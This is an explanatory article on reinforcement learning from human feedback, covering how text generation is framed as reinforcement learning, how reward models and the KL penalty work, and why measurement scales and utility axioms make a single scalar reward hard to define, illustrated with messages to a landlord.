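# Turning Human Judgements of Text into a Reward: Why a Single Number Is Hard to Define

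## How writing text is described as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where a system tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make the reward as large as possible on average. Early work focused on games and control problems, where a computer can calculate the reward itself, for example from the score in a game or the time a simulated pole stays upright. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, which write text one small piece at a time and are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

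A language model first learns by imitating a very large body of existing text, but this alone does not make it good at answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that has had only this training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with scraps of web text about a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Further training turns such a model into one that answers and stops. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widespread form of this further training, people judge the model's responses, developers turn the judgements into a reward, and the model learns to write responses that earn more of it.

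The difficulty is making the reward. People can call a text toxic, prefer one text to another, or rate a text four out of five. Each of these judgements carries different information, but reinforcement learning uses only a single number per response. What that number must mean depends on how writing text fits into a theory made for games and machines.

### States, actions and episodes

Reinforcement learning uses a few basic terms, which Lambert introduces with the example of a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature, and the *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes this rule. A *transition* is the change from one state to the next, as the room warms or cools according to physics that the thermostat cannot alter. The *reward* is 1 when the temperature is within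 two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward per episode as possible, on average.

Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's deposit, and the tenant asks a language model to write the landlord a message. The policy is the language model. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, define the other terms. The state is the prompt (the tenant's request) together with all the tokens the model has written so far, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The action is the choice of the next token. The transition only appends that token to the text. If the message so far reads "Please return my" and the model picks "deposit", the next state is always "Please return my deposit". No opponent or physical environment affects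 the next state, so the only randomness is in how the model picks each token.

The episode ends when the model picks a token that marks the end of the text or when it reaches a length limit. The model receives a reward only then. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the reward for a token as zero unless the token is the end marker, in which case it equals the reward for the complete response. This kind of problem is called a Markov decision process, which means that the present state holds everything from the past that matters for what comes next. Text meets that condition because the state is the whole past.

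### The whole response as one action

The complete response can also be treated as one action, with the prompt as the state and a single reward at the end. This setup is called a *contextual bandit*. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine on which each pull of the lever brings one payout and has no effect on the next. "Contextual" means that the player sees something before acting, in this case the prompt. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) presents the token-level and whole-response descriptions together, and both are in common use.

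| | Thermostat | Text, token by token | Text, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | temperature of the room | prompt plus tokens so far | prompt |
| Action | heater on or off | next token | complete response |
| Transition | room warms or cools | token joins the end of the text | none |
| Reward | at every step | at the last token only | once |

A simple identity connects the two descriptions of text. A model's probability of writing a whole response is the product of its probabilities of writing each token in turn, so the logarithms add up:

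$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that one, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy writes $y$ after $x$. REINFORCE, a basic training rule, changes the model's parameters to raise $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ in proportion to $R - b$, where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. The response becomes more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. Because $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the sum of $\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over all tokens, the update gives every token in the response the same weight.

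A convenient baseline is the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four messages to the landlord, and they earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The message with a reward of 6 gets a push of 6 − 2 = +4, because the other three average 2. The message with a reward of 1 gets a push of 1 − 3.67 = −2.67, because the others average 3.67. This method doesn't require estimating how good a half-written message is.

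The token-level description makes it possible to give different tokens in a response different amounts of credit. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, trains an additional network to predict, at each token, the reward that the finished response will get. A token's credit depends on the difference between the final reward and the prediction at that token. In Lambert's example, the final reward is 0.73. The network predicts 0.45 at the first token of the answer and 0.73 at the last, so the first token receives a credit of 0.28 and the last receives none. However, these predictions are guesses based on unfinished responses, and PPO needs a lot of memory because a developer may have to load four models at once.

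Researchers disagree about whether treating each token as a separate action helps. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that the sheer number of actions makes training unstable, since a model such as GPT-2 chooses among some 50,000 tokens at every step. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, reply that few of these are real options, because a model that has already learned to write puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step. In their experiments, PPO achieved higher reward when it relied less on its predictions and more on the reward it actually received. A basic method without PPO's refinements beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win-rate, and treating the whole response as one action did not reduce quality. This is good evidence that token-level detail does not help for responses of ordinary length. It also fits how the reward is made, since people judge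 only whole responses. *From r to Q* (2024) describes it as a contradiction that developers usually learn the reward for whole responses, as in a bandit, and then optimise it token by token.

### Credit for single tokens

Applying the same reward to every part of a text seems crude when some parts are good and others are bad. Suppose the message to the landlord cites the right legal deadline and then calls the landlord a thief. A low reward makes both sentences less probable, and a high one makes both more probable. Researchers use the term *credit assignment* for finding out which actions earned a reward. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a model that writes a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. Other rewards outweigh the penalty for that error, so training reinforces the entire query, including the wrong column.

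Over many responses such errors tend to cancel. The insult and the deadline each appear in some messages and not in others, so the average push separates their effects. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) argues that the total reward of each response is enough in general, and supports this with a theorem that still allows a method to model single tokens. The theorem leaves open how many responses are needed, which depends heavily on their length. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey by Zhang (2026), reports that a response in early RLHF ran to about 500 tokens. A model working through hard competition mathematics writes 10,000 to 30,000 or more, and an agent, a model that acts over many turns with tools such as a web browser, routinely uses 100,000 to 500,000. Zhang concludes that equal credit works for the shorter texts but becomes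 less and less informative for agents, because one wrong step at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

Writing a single message to a landlord avoids two complications that can arise with agents. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that an agent's next state includes whatever the environment sends back, so it no longer follows with certainty from the model's own words. Zhang proves that a record of the text, the action and the outcome may not be enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt, if something outside the record influenced both the action and its effect.

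Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a *discount factor*, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, to shrink a reward for every step between an action and that reward. RLHF developers nearly always set $\gamma$ to 1, so the delay has no effect. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first token of a 500-token response would be credited with less than 1% of the final reward, and Lambert sees no principled reason to value the opening of a text less than its end.

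Another approach is to judge the whole response and then divide the reward among its parts. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each phrase or sentence its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the average amount by which the reward rises when that piece is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the pieces could be added. The shares add up to the original reward, so the best policy stays the same. In tests on sentiment, summaries and following instructions, training converged faster than with the undivided reward. However, *SCAR* calculates the shares by scoring texts with blanks in place of the missing pieces, while the people whose judgements underlie the reward compared complete texts. The method also only redistributes a judgement of the whole response. People can judge the parts directly, but this is more expensive.

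### Where the reward comes from

This description assumes that the reward is already defined. In chess it is, because the rules define a win and a program can check for one. Lambert notes that in standard reinforcement learning the reward is a fixed part of the environment, which the designer of the learner cannot change. For text, the environment is little more than the sequence of tokens so far, and adding a token returns no reward. A program can check the result of some tasks, such as a sum or a piece of code, but it cannot check the message to the landlord in that way. The landlord may eventually pay or refuse, but training uses thousands of messages that nobody will ever send, and a payment would still not show whether a more civil message would have worked as well.

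Early researchers filled the gap with formulas that count shared words. BLEU, a measure for translation, counts how many of the short word sequences in a machine's output also occur in a human translation. ROUGE, common for summaries, mainly does the reverse, counting how many of the word sequences in a human-written summary also occur in the machine's output. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) treated text generation as reinforcement learning, with one of these measures as the reward at the end of the sequence. These measures are attractive because a computer can calculate either one instantly for any output, as long as there is a human-written text for comparison.

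Raising BLEU or ROUGE scores through reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the text. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that reinforcement learning raised BLEU for English-to-French translation but barely improved human ratings. This is weak evidence against BLEU, because the raters saw only 500 examples and the BLEU gain was small, at 0.81 points in a version that combined eight models. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) gives clearer evidence. Raters scored summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 10 without knowing which system had written them. The model that learned from ROUGE alone scored highest on two versions of ROUGE, but its summaries were the least readable in the experiment and often had short, broken-off sentences towards the end. A model that combined ROUGE with imitation of human summaries was rated best on both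 readability and relevance. Word overlap is also a poor guide to meaning, since "I will drop this claim" and "I will not drop this claim" differ by only one word.

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI replaced the formula with a *reward model*, which learns from human judgements to predict a reward for any response. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), they asked people to pick the best of four texts, trained a reward model on the choices, and then trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored higher. With 5,000 choices, GPT-2 learned to continue a story in a more cheerful or more vivid style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising went less smoothly. After 60,000 judgements, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters liked these summaries, possibly because some of them used copying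 as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned that shortcut as well as the raters' opinions of the summaries.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked on the same problem with larger models and closer supervision of the raters. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Raters see two summaries of the same Reddit post and choose the better one.
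2. A reward model learns from these comparisons. It starts as a copy of a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, and training adjusts it so that the preferred summary tends to get the larger number. (The formula behind this step is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns frequencies of choice into differences between numbers.)
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy, with the reward model's output as the reward for the entire summary.

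The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation. Raters also preferred summaries from training on the reward model to summaries from training on ROUGE. For the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model, longer summaries explained about a third of the advantage over imitation. The researchers chose to shift all the rewards so that the human-written summaries would average 0.

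### The training objective

The third step has a standard formula, which both of these projects used in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\, r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

- $x$ is a prompt, which the developers draw from a collection of prompts $D$, and $y$ is a response that the policy writes to it.
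- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, that is, the language model in training. The letter $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it was before this stage.
- $r_\phi(x, y)$ is the reward model's output for the response. Its own parameters, $\phi$, stay fixed while the policy learns.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developers choose. It sets the price of drifting from the reference model.
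- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and over the policy's responses, and $\max_\theta$ is the instruction to look for the parameters that make this average as large as possible.

The term after the minus sign is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. If the trained model is ten times as likely as the reference model to write a certain response, the logarithm is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.23 and a reward of 1.5 falls to 1.27. A response that has become less likely gets a small bonus instead. The average of the logarithm over everything the trained model writes is the KL divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models behave identically. In the token-level description, the logarithm splits into one term per token, so each token gets its own share of the penalty, while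 the text is scored only at the end.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on one kind of response, and it keeps responses close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's output is more trustworthy. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the reward left out part of what they wanted from the model. When Ramamurthy and colleagues trained models without the penalty, the models easily reached a high reward at the expense of fluency. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026, although many developers who train models to reason on checkable problems have switched it off.

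Lambert derives the exact form of the best possible policy under this objective, here written $\pi^{*}$. For any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, it fixes how often the policy writes one relative to the other:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot e^{\,(r_\phi(x, y_1) - r_\phi(x, y_2))/\beta}$$

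To get the ratio of two messages' probabilities under the ideal policy, the formula takes their ratio under the reference model and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference between their rewards. Suppose the reference model writes two messages equally often and $\beta$ is 0.5. If their rewards differ by 1, the ideal policy writes the higher-reward message about 7 times as often as the other. If they differ by 2, it writes it about 55 times as often. What the model writes therefore depends on the size of the difference between rewards, which a person or a system has to supply.

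### Three messages to a landlord

Suppose the model has written three messages for the tenant. Response A is firm and polite, Response B is effective but insulting, and Response C is courteous but useless. Five hypothetical raters score each response from 1 to 5 and say whether they consider it toxic. None of them considers A or C toxic.

| Rater | A: firm and polite | B: effective but insulting | C: courteous and useless | Calls B toxic? |
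|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | yes |

The objective has room for one number per response. Which reward should A get, which should B get, and which should C get?

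## What a number must mean before it can be maximised

The simplest way to calculate a reward for each of the three messages to the landlord is to average the five raters' scores. The firm and polite message (A) then gets 4.2, the insulting one (B) 3.0 and the useless one (C) 2.2. Averaging assumes that each score measures how good the message is and that the scores can meaningfully be added and divided, and neither assumption is safe, even with a single rater.

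### Rating, preference, utility and reward

A *rating* is the score a person reports, such as Rater 1's 5 for B and 4 for A. A *preference* is a relation between two things, such as Rater 1 wanting the tenant to send B rather than A. The same preference can lead to different ratings. A rater who prefers B may still score it below A because the instructions ask for civility, and two raters with the same preferences may use different parts of the scale.

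A *utility* is a number assigned to each outcome so that, of any two uncertain prospects, a person prefers the one with the higher average. A language model is such a prospect, since nobody knows in advance which message it will write. A *reward* is the number that training maximises. It can come from a formula, a reward model or a single rater, and training runs the same way whether or not it matches anybody's utility. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, only through the preferences it represents, so two different sets of rewards can mean the same thing.

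*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) explains that using preferences as a reward assumes that preferences and goals exist, that all of them can be quantified and measured, and that a higher reward corresponds to better behaviour. Each assumption can be disputed. The paper reports that some behavioural economists doubt that preferences exist and regard them as a convenient summary of habits, norms and legal constraints. A minority of economists think that preferences exist but are prohibitively hard to measure, because people also have preferences about their own preferences and about other people's. The last assumption has failed in practice, for example when the summaries with the highest ROUGE scores were the least readable.

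The word "reward" comes from research on animal behaviour, and the mathematics from control engineering, where the goal is usually clear, such as using as little energy as possible. In those settings the same state and action always give the same reward. Lambert and colleagues point out that human preferences drift over time and depend on context, and that RLHF adopted the mathematics without the conditions it was designed for.

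### Ordinal and cardinal scales

Whether numbers can be averaged depends on the kind of scale they belong to. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the standard classification, which sorts scales by which changes to their numbers preserve what the numbers express.

| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | Typical summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | numbers on football players | swapping any number for another unused one | most common value |
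| Ordinal | hardness of minerals | any change that keeps the order | median |
| Interval | temperature in Celsius | multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | mean |
| Ratio | length, weight | multiplying by a positive number | mean, and statements such as "twice as long" |

Economists make a similar distinction between *ordinal* utility, where only the order counts, and *cardinal* utility, where the differences count as well. Cardinal utility is an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. It has no natural zero, so we can't sensibly call one message twice as good as another, but we can say that the step from C to A is twice the step from A to B.

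Averaging depends on those differences. Suppose that model P always writes messages that score 3, while model Q writes messages that score 1 half the time and 4 half the time. P has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. If a 4 instead counts as 8 and a 5 as 9, with the lower scores unchanged, every message keeps its place in the order, but Q now has the higher average, 4.5 to 3. Q comes out ahead whenever the step from 3 to 4 is larger than the step from 1 to 3. An ordinal scale contains no information about the size of a step, so ordinal scores alone cannot determine which model is better on average.

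The same thing happens during training. In the earlier example of REINFORCE, four messages earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The message with a reward of 3 gets no push in either direction, because the other three also average 3. If the best message earns 9 instead of 6, the others average 4, and training makes the message with a reward of 3 less probable, even though its text and rank haven't changed.

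Ranking the responses would be enough in the special case of a single prompt, no KL penalty, and a model that can write any response. The best policy would then always write the top-ranked response, however the scores are spaced. But a real model answers every prompt with the same parameters, so a change that improves its letters may make its recipes worse. Whether that change counts as an improvement overall depends on the average reward, and therefore on how the scores are spaced.

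Stevens thought that "in the strictest propriety" nobody should take the mean of ordinal data, but he accepted the practice because it often leads to useful results. He warned that the mean is wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Statisticians have objected to his classification of scales. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its modern users ignore the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. That dispute is mainly about which statistics a researcher may use on a set of data. It does little to justify averaging an ordinal reward, because the reversal between P and Q follows from arithmetic, and the training objective takes an average whatever the scale is called.

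### Changes that make no difference

A cardinal reward still leaves some freedom. Developers may replace $r(x, y)$ with $a \cdot r(x, y) + b(x)$, where $a$ is one positive number for all prompts and $b(x)$ is any number that depends only on the prompt. The average reward becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\,a \cdot r(x, y) + b(x)\,] = a \cdot \mathbb{E}[\,r(x, y)\,] + \mathbb{E}[\,b(x)\,]$$

The last term is the same for every policy, because the model does not choose its prompts. The factor $a$ scales all the averages equally, so whichever policy was better before is still better. This is why Stiennon and colleagues could shift their rewards so that human-written summaries averaged 0 without changing what the model should learn.

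If $b$ also depended on the response, it could add a bonus for length. If $a$ differed between prompts, some prompts would count for more than others. Suppose that half the prompts ask for letters and half for recipes. One model averages a reward of 3 on letters and 1 on recipes, and another averages 1 and 2, so the first has the higher overall average, 2 to 1.5. Multiplying only the recipe rewards by 4 gives the second model the higher average, 4.5 to 3.5, although the ranking of responses to each prompt is unchanged.

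The KL penalty removes part of this freedom. With the penalty, the quantity to maximise for each response is

$$a \cdot r + b(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = a \left[\, r - \frac{\beta}{a} \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \,\right] + b(x)$$

Multiplying the reward by $a$ therefore has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a$. In the earlier example of two messages whose rewards differ by 1, doubling every reward would make the ideal policy favour the better one by about 55 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. The offset $b(x)$ still has no effect, because the ideal policy depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. If a developer switches to a reward model whose outputs are twice as spread out and leaves $\beta$ unchanged, they will get a different language model, even if the two reward models differ in no other way.

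### When a suitable number exists

Preferences are only comparisons, so there may be no set of numbers whose averages match them. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when such numbers exist. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with probabilities attached. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) applies the theorem to text by treating a language model as a lottery over everything it might write.

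Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be models, let $X \succsim Y$ mean that a person likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and let $X \sim Y$ mean that the person is indifferent. The expression $pX + (1-p)Z$ stands for a mixed system that answers with $X$ with probability $p$ and with $Z$ otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two models, $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$.
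- *Continuity*: if $X \succsim Y \succsim Z$, there is some $p$ for which $pX + (1-p)Z \sim Y$.
- *Independence*: $X \succsim Y$ exactly when $pX + (1-p)Z \succsim pY + (1-p)Z$, for any $Z$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

A person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility $u$ for single texts such that the person prefers whichever model has the higher average $u$. The utility is unique except that $a \cdot u + b$, with $a$ positive, represents the same preferences.

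The completeness axiom rules out having no view about how two options compare. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, contrast someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana, which the axiom allows, with someone who cannot compare justice with mercy at all. A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from a missing preference. If a rater is indifferent between A and B, correcting a typing error in B should make the rater prefer B. If the rater still cannot choose, the preference is missing, which seems quite possible when one message is more effective and the other more decent. Raters also cannot compare two models directly, because nobody can read everything a model might write, but this only makes a preference hard to discover and does not show that there is none.

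Transitivity fails if a rater uses a different standard for each pair. Someone might prefer A to B because it is civil, B to C because it may get the deposit back, and C to A because it is gentler. No numbers can fit that cycle, since A would need a larger number than B, B a larger one than C, and C a larger one than A. Lambert and colleagues list this as one way measured preferences can depart from the theory. The rater would probably agree to revise one of the three choices, so this objection is weaker than the next one.

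### One offensive output

Independence is hard to defend when some texts make an entire system unusable. Suppose that $X$ writes better letters than $Y$, neither ever writes anything offensive, and $Z$ writes racial slurs. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky observe that mixing a little of $Z$ into both models may force a company to withdraw both, because of public outcry or the risk of a lawsuit. Independence requires a company that preferred $X$ to $Y$ to keep that preference after the mixing, but the company is indifferent between two products that it cannot sell.

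Giving the slur a very low utility does not help. Suppose the letters of $X$ have a utility of 3, those of $Y$ 2, and a slur −100, and each mixed system writes a slur once in 1,000 responses. The averages are then about 2.90 and 1.90. The gap remains almost exactly 1 because the slur lowers both averages by almost the same amount, and a utility of −1,000,000 would leave the same gap.

The theorem does apply to the company's real outcomes, such as "profitable product" and "withdrawn product", because the company's preferences among those are orderly. But this does not define a reward for training, which needs a number for each response. On this account, the value of a good letter depends on what the model writes to other people, since the letter is worth nothing if the system is withdrawn.

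Other people may still prefer the mixed system with the better letters, but insist that no quality of letters could make up for even the smallest chance of a slur. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies such preferences, in which one outcome is "infinitely bad". They satisfy independence but violate continuity. If $Z$ always writes slurs, no mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is exactly as good as $Y$, because any share of $Z$, however small, makes the mixture worse than $Y$, and with no share of $Z$ it is better. Building on a result by Melvin Hausner from the 1950s, the paper proves that a single number cannot represent these preferences, but two numbers in order of priority can. This ranking compares the chance of disaster first and uses ordinary quality only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters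 match.

In practice, a single large penalty can come close to a strict priority. Suppose that letters are worth between 1 and 5 points and that nobody can detect a difference in the rate of slurs smaller than 1 in 10,000. A penalty of more than 40,000 points per slur then gives the same ranking as the strict priority, because even the smallest detectable difference lowers the average reward by more than 4 points, the largest possible difference between letters. But one response in the training data can then outweigh thousands of others, so the method is less convincing for training than it is mathematically.

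Many rules about offensive text are limits rather than absolute bans, and limits also break independence. Suppose a company wants the most helpful model that is offensive in at most 1 response in 1,000. $X$ scores 5 for helpfulness but is offensive twice in 1,000 responses, while $Y$ scores 3 and is never offensive, so the company prefers $Y$. The company then mixes each of them half and half with a third model that also scores 3 and is never offensive. The mixture with $X$ scores 4 and is offensive once in 1,000 responses, which is allowed. The mixture with $Y$ scores 3, so the company now prefers the mixture with $X$, even though it mixed the same model into both. Bowling and colleagues give an example with this structure and show that such limits can also violate continuity.

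### Whether every goal can be a reward

These cases belong to a wider debate about reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If this is true, the only problem with text is finding the right signal.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, make the best-known case for reward in *Reward is enough*. They mainly argue that an agent that maximises a simple reward in a rich environment would develop perception, language and social intelligence along the way, as a squirrel needs memory and planning to avoid hunger. Their model case is AlphaZero, which learned to play Go with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and discovered new openings without being rewarded for them. They are more cautious about which goals can be expressed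 as rewards. They claim this for "a wide variety of goals", including weighted combinations of several objectives, and leave "all goals" to Sutton's hypothesis. They add that people can supply the reward through thumbs-up buttons or questionnaires, even for a goal as vague as "I'll know it when I see it". This shows that people can produce a number, but not that the average of such numbers ranks two systems as those people would.

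Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that most real tasks have several conflicting objectives and that an agent should receive a separate reward for each. A weighted sum of objectives can never select some of the compromises that people may want, and no single number can express a strict order of priority. An agent with separate rewards can also adapt quickly when priorities change, while an agent that has only received the total lacks the information to do so. Silver and colleagues had treated other kinds of reward problem as special cases of the single-reward problem. Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry.

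The point about strict priorities is correct, and Shakerinava and colleagues have since made it precise. The point about weighted sums is less damaging for text, because the reward for a complete response need not be a weighted sum. It could be the lower of the response's scores for civility and effectiveness, which would favour balanced messages. The difficulty still applies when the goal concerns the model's behaviour across many responses, as with the limit on offensive ones.

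Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot always pick out a given set of acceptable policies. In a grid where the state is the agent's position, for example, no such reward makes the four policies "always go left", "always go right", "always go up" and "always go down" better than all others. They also give an efficient method that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. When they tried it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, in nearly all the conditions they tested some sets had no suitable reward, so the failures are not confined to contrived examples.

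This problem does not arise within one response, because the state contains everything written so far, but it does arise across responses. Suppose a publisher will accept British spelling in all letters or American spelling in all letters, but not a mixture. If a reward for single responses makes both consistent policies the best, it makes the mixed ones equally good. With two prompts, there are four rewards, one for each spelling of each letter. The two consistent policies must earn the same total, say 10, if both are to be the best. The two mixed policies use the same four rewards in different pairs, so their totals must add up to 20. Neither can earn more than 10, so each earns exactly 10.

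Bowling and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is true under certain conditions and false otherwise. If the reward may depend on the entire history, the four axioms are sufficient, because the reward for each step can be the change in utility that the step brings. If the reward may depend only on the latest step, a fifth axiom is also necessary. It requires that placing the same step before two possible futures always shrinks the difference in utility between them by the same factor, whatever those futures are. The fifth axiom hardly matters for a language model, because the reward arrives at the end and can take the whole text into account, but the other four are still necessary.

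More recent contributions mostly accept this result and dispute how often the conditions hold. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals that leave no room for values that people cannot compare or measure against each other. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) objects instead to independence. It accepts that a fixed formula can combine several drives, but hunger and danger have lethal limits, and an animal needs to stay within those limits more than it needs to maximise anything. Abel and Ho classify limits, ranked priorities and goals that are satisfied by "good enough" as alternatives that can express more than a standard reward. The choice between them matters in practice, because Shakerinava and colleagues find that the best policies under ranked priorities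 keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary reinforcement learning, while those under limits do not.

So the reward hypothesis is mostly true for the letter to the landlord. A person with reasonably orderly preferences about single messages has a utility for them, which could serve as a reward. The exceptions are missing preferences, absolute priorities and rules about the model's conduct as a whole.

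### Whether a rater can report it

A utility can exist without anyone being able to write it down. The theorem derives the number from choices among gambles, but raters normally judge one text or one pair of texts at a time. They may have perfectly consistent preferences and still not know their utility for a message, much as people can tell which of two rooms is warmer without knowing either temperature.

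The theorem suggests a way to test whether the scores are cardinal. Rater 1 scored B at 5, A at 4 and C at 2. We can set the utility of B to 1 and that of C to 0, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary. We then ask the rater to choose between a model that always writes A and one that writes B with probability $p$ and C otherwise, and vary $p$ until the rater is indifferent. That value of $p$ is the utility of A. If the scores are cardinal, it should be (4 − 2) / (5 − 2), or about 0.67.

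Suppose that the rater says 0.9, because a dependable letter is worth a lot to a tenant who will send only one. The scores then lead to the wrong model. A model that writes B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time has an average score of 4.4, which beats the 4 for always writing A. Its utility is 0.8, which is less than 0.9. Training on the scores would favour a gamble that the rater would turn down, even though the rater put all three messages in the right order. (Whether real scores behave like this is a question for experiments, and there is evidence that they are not cardinal.)

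Bowling and colleagues show that differences in preference can also be compared without numbers. Preferring A to B by as much as C to D is the same as being indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C. So a person can reveal the size of a preference through choices, provided the choices involve chance. Choices between single texts involve no chance, which is one reason why even unlimited comparisons of this kind may fail to identify the best model.

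Psychologists have found many situations where people's choices among gambles violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person's goals differ from the behaviour they produce, and that irrational behaviour does not prove the goals irrational. This is a fair defence of the claim that a utility exists, but it makes it harder to claim that developers can infer that utility from ratings, because behaviour on a rating form is all they have. Lambert and colleagues note that the way options appear on a screen affects which one people prefer, and that raters' preferences may shift as they work through many examples, although training treats each judgement as independent.

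Questions about gambles are also slow and tiring to answer, and few people could be sure whether their answer is 0.85 or 0.9. A developer who needs tens of thousands of judgements will ask for something easier, such as a label, a choice or a score, and then use a formula to supply the distances the raters did not report.

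## Yes-or-no labels: the case of toxicity

The easiest question to ask a rater has two possible answers. A *binary label* records the answer as a number, here 1 if the rater calls a message toxic and 0 if not. Two values have only one step between them, so the labels avoid the problem of uneven steps on a 1-to-5 scale. The average is easy to interpret because it is the fraction of verdicts that were "toxic". But every toxic verdict counts the same, whether the rater found the message slightly rude or frightening.

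### What "toxicity 0.8" can mean

A single yes-or-no label can't be 0.8, so a figure like "toxicity 0.8" must come from several labels or from a program. In the landlord example, three of the five raters called the insulting message (B) toxic, and even these five labels can be summarized by more than one number.

| Quantity | Value for B | What 0.8 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's verdict | 0 for Raters 1 and 2, 1 for the others | an 80% chance that this rater says yes |
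| Majority verdict | 1 | an 80% chance that most raters say yes |
| Share of raters who say yes | 0.6 | 8 out of 10 raters said yes |
| A classifier's estimate of the share | depends on the classifier | a prediction that 8 out of 10 would say yes |
| Severity | unknown, because nobody asked | a serious offence on some scale |

These quantities can differ widely. If 80% of all readers would call a message toxic, one reader picked at random has an 80% chance of calling it toxic, but a majority of five random readers has a 94% chance. If only about 67% of all readers would call it toxic, a majority of five still has an 80% chance of doing so.

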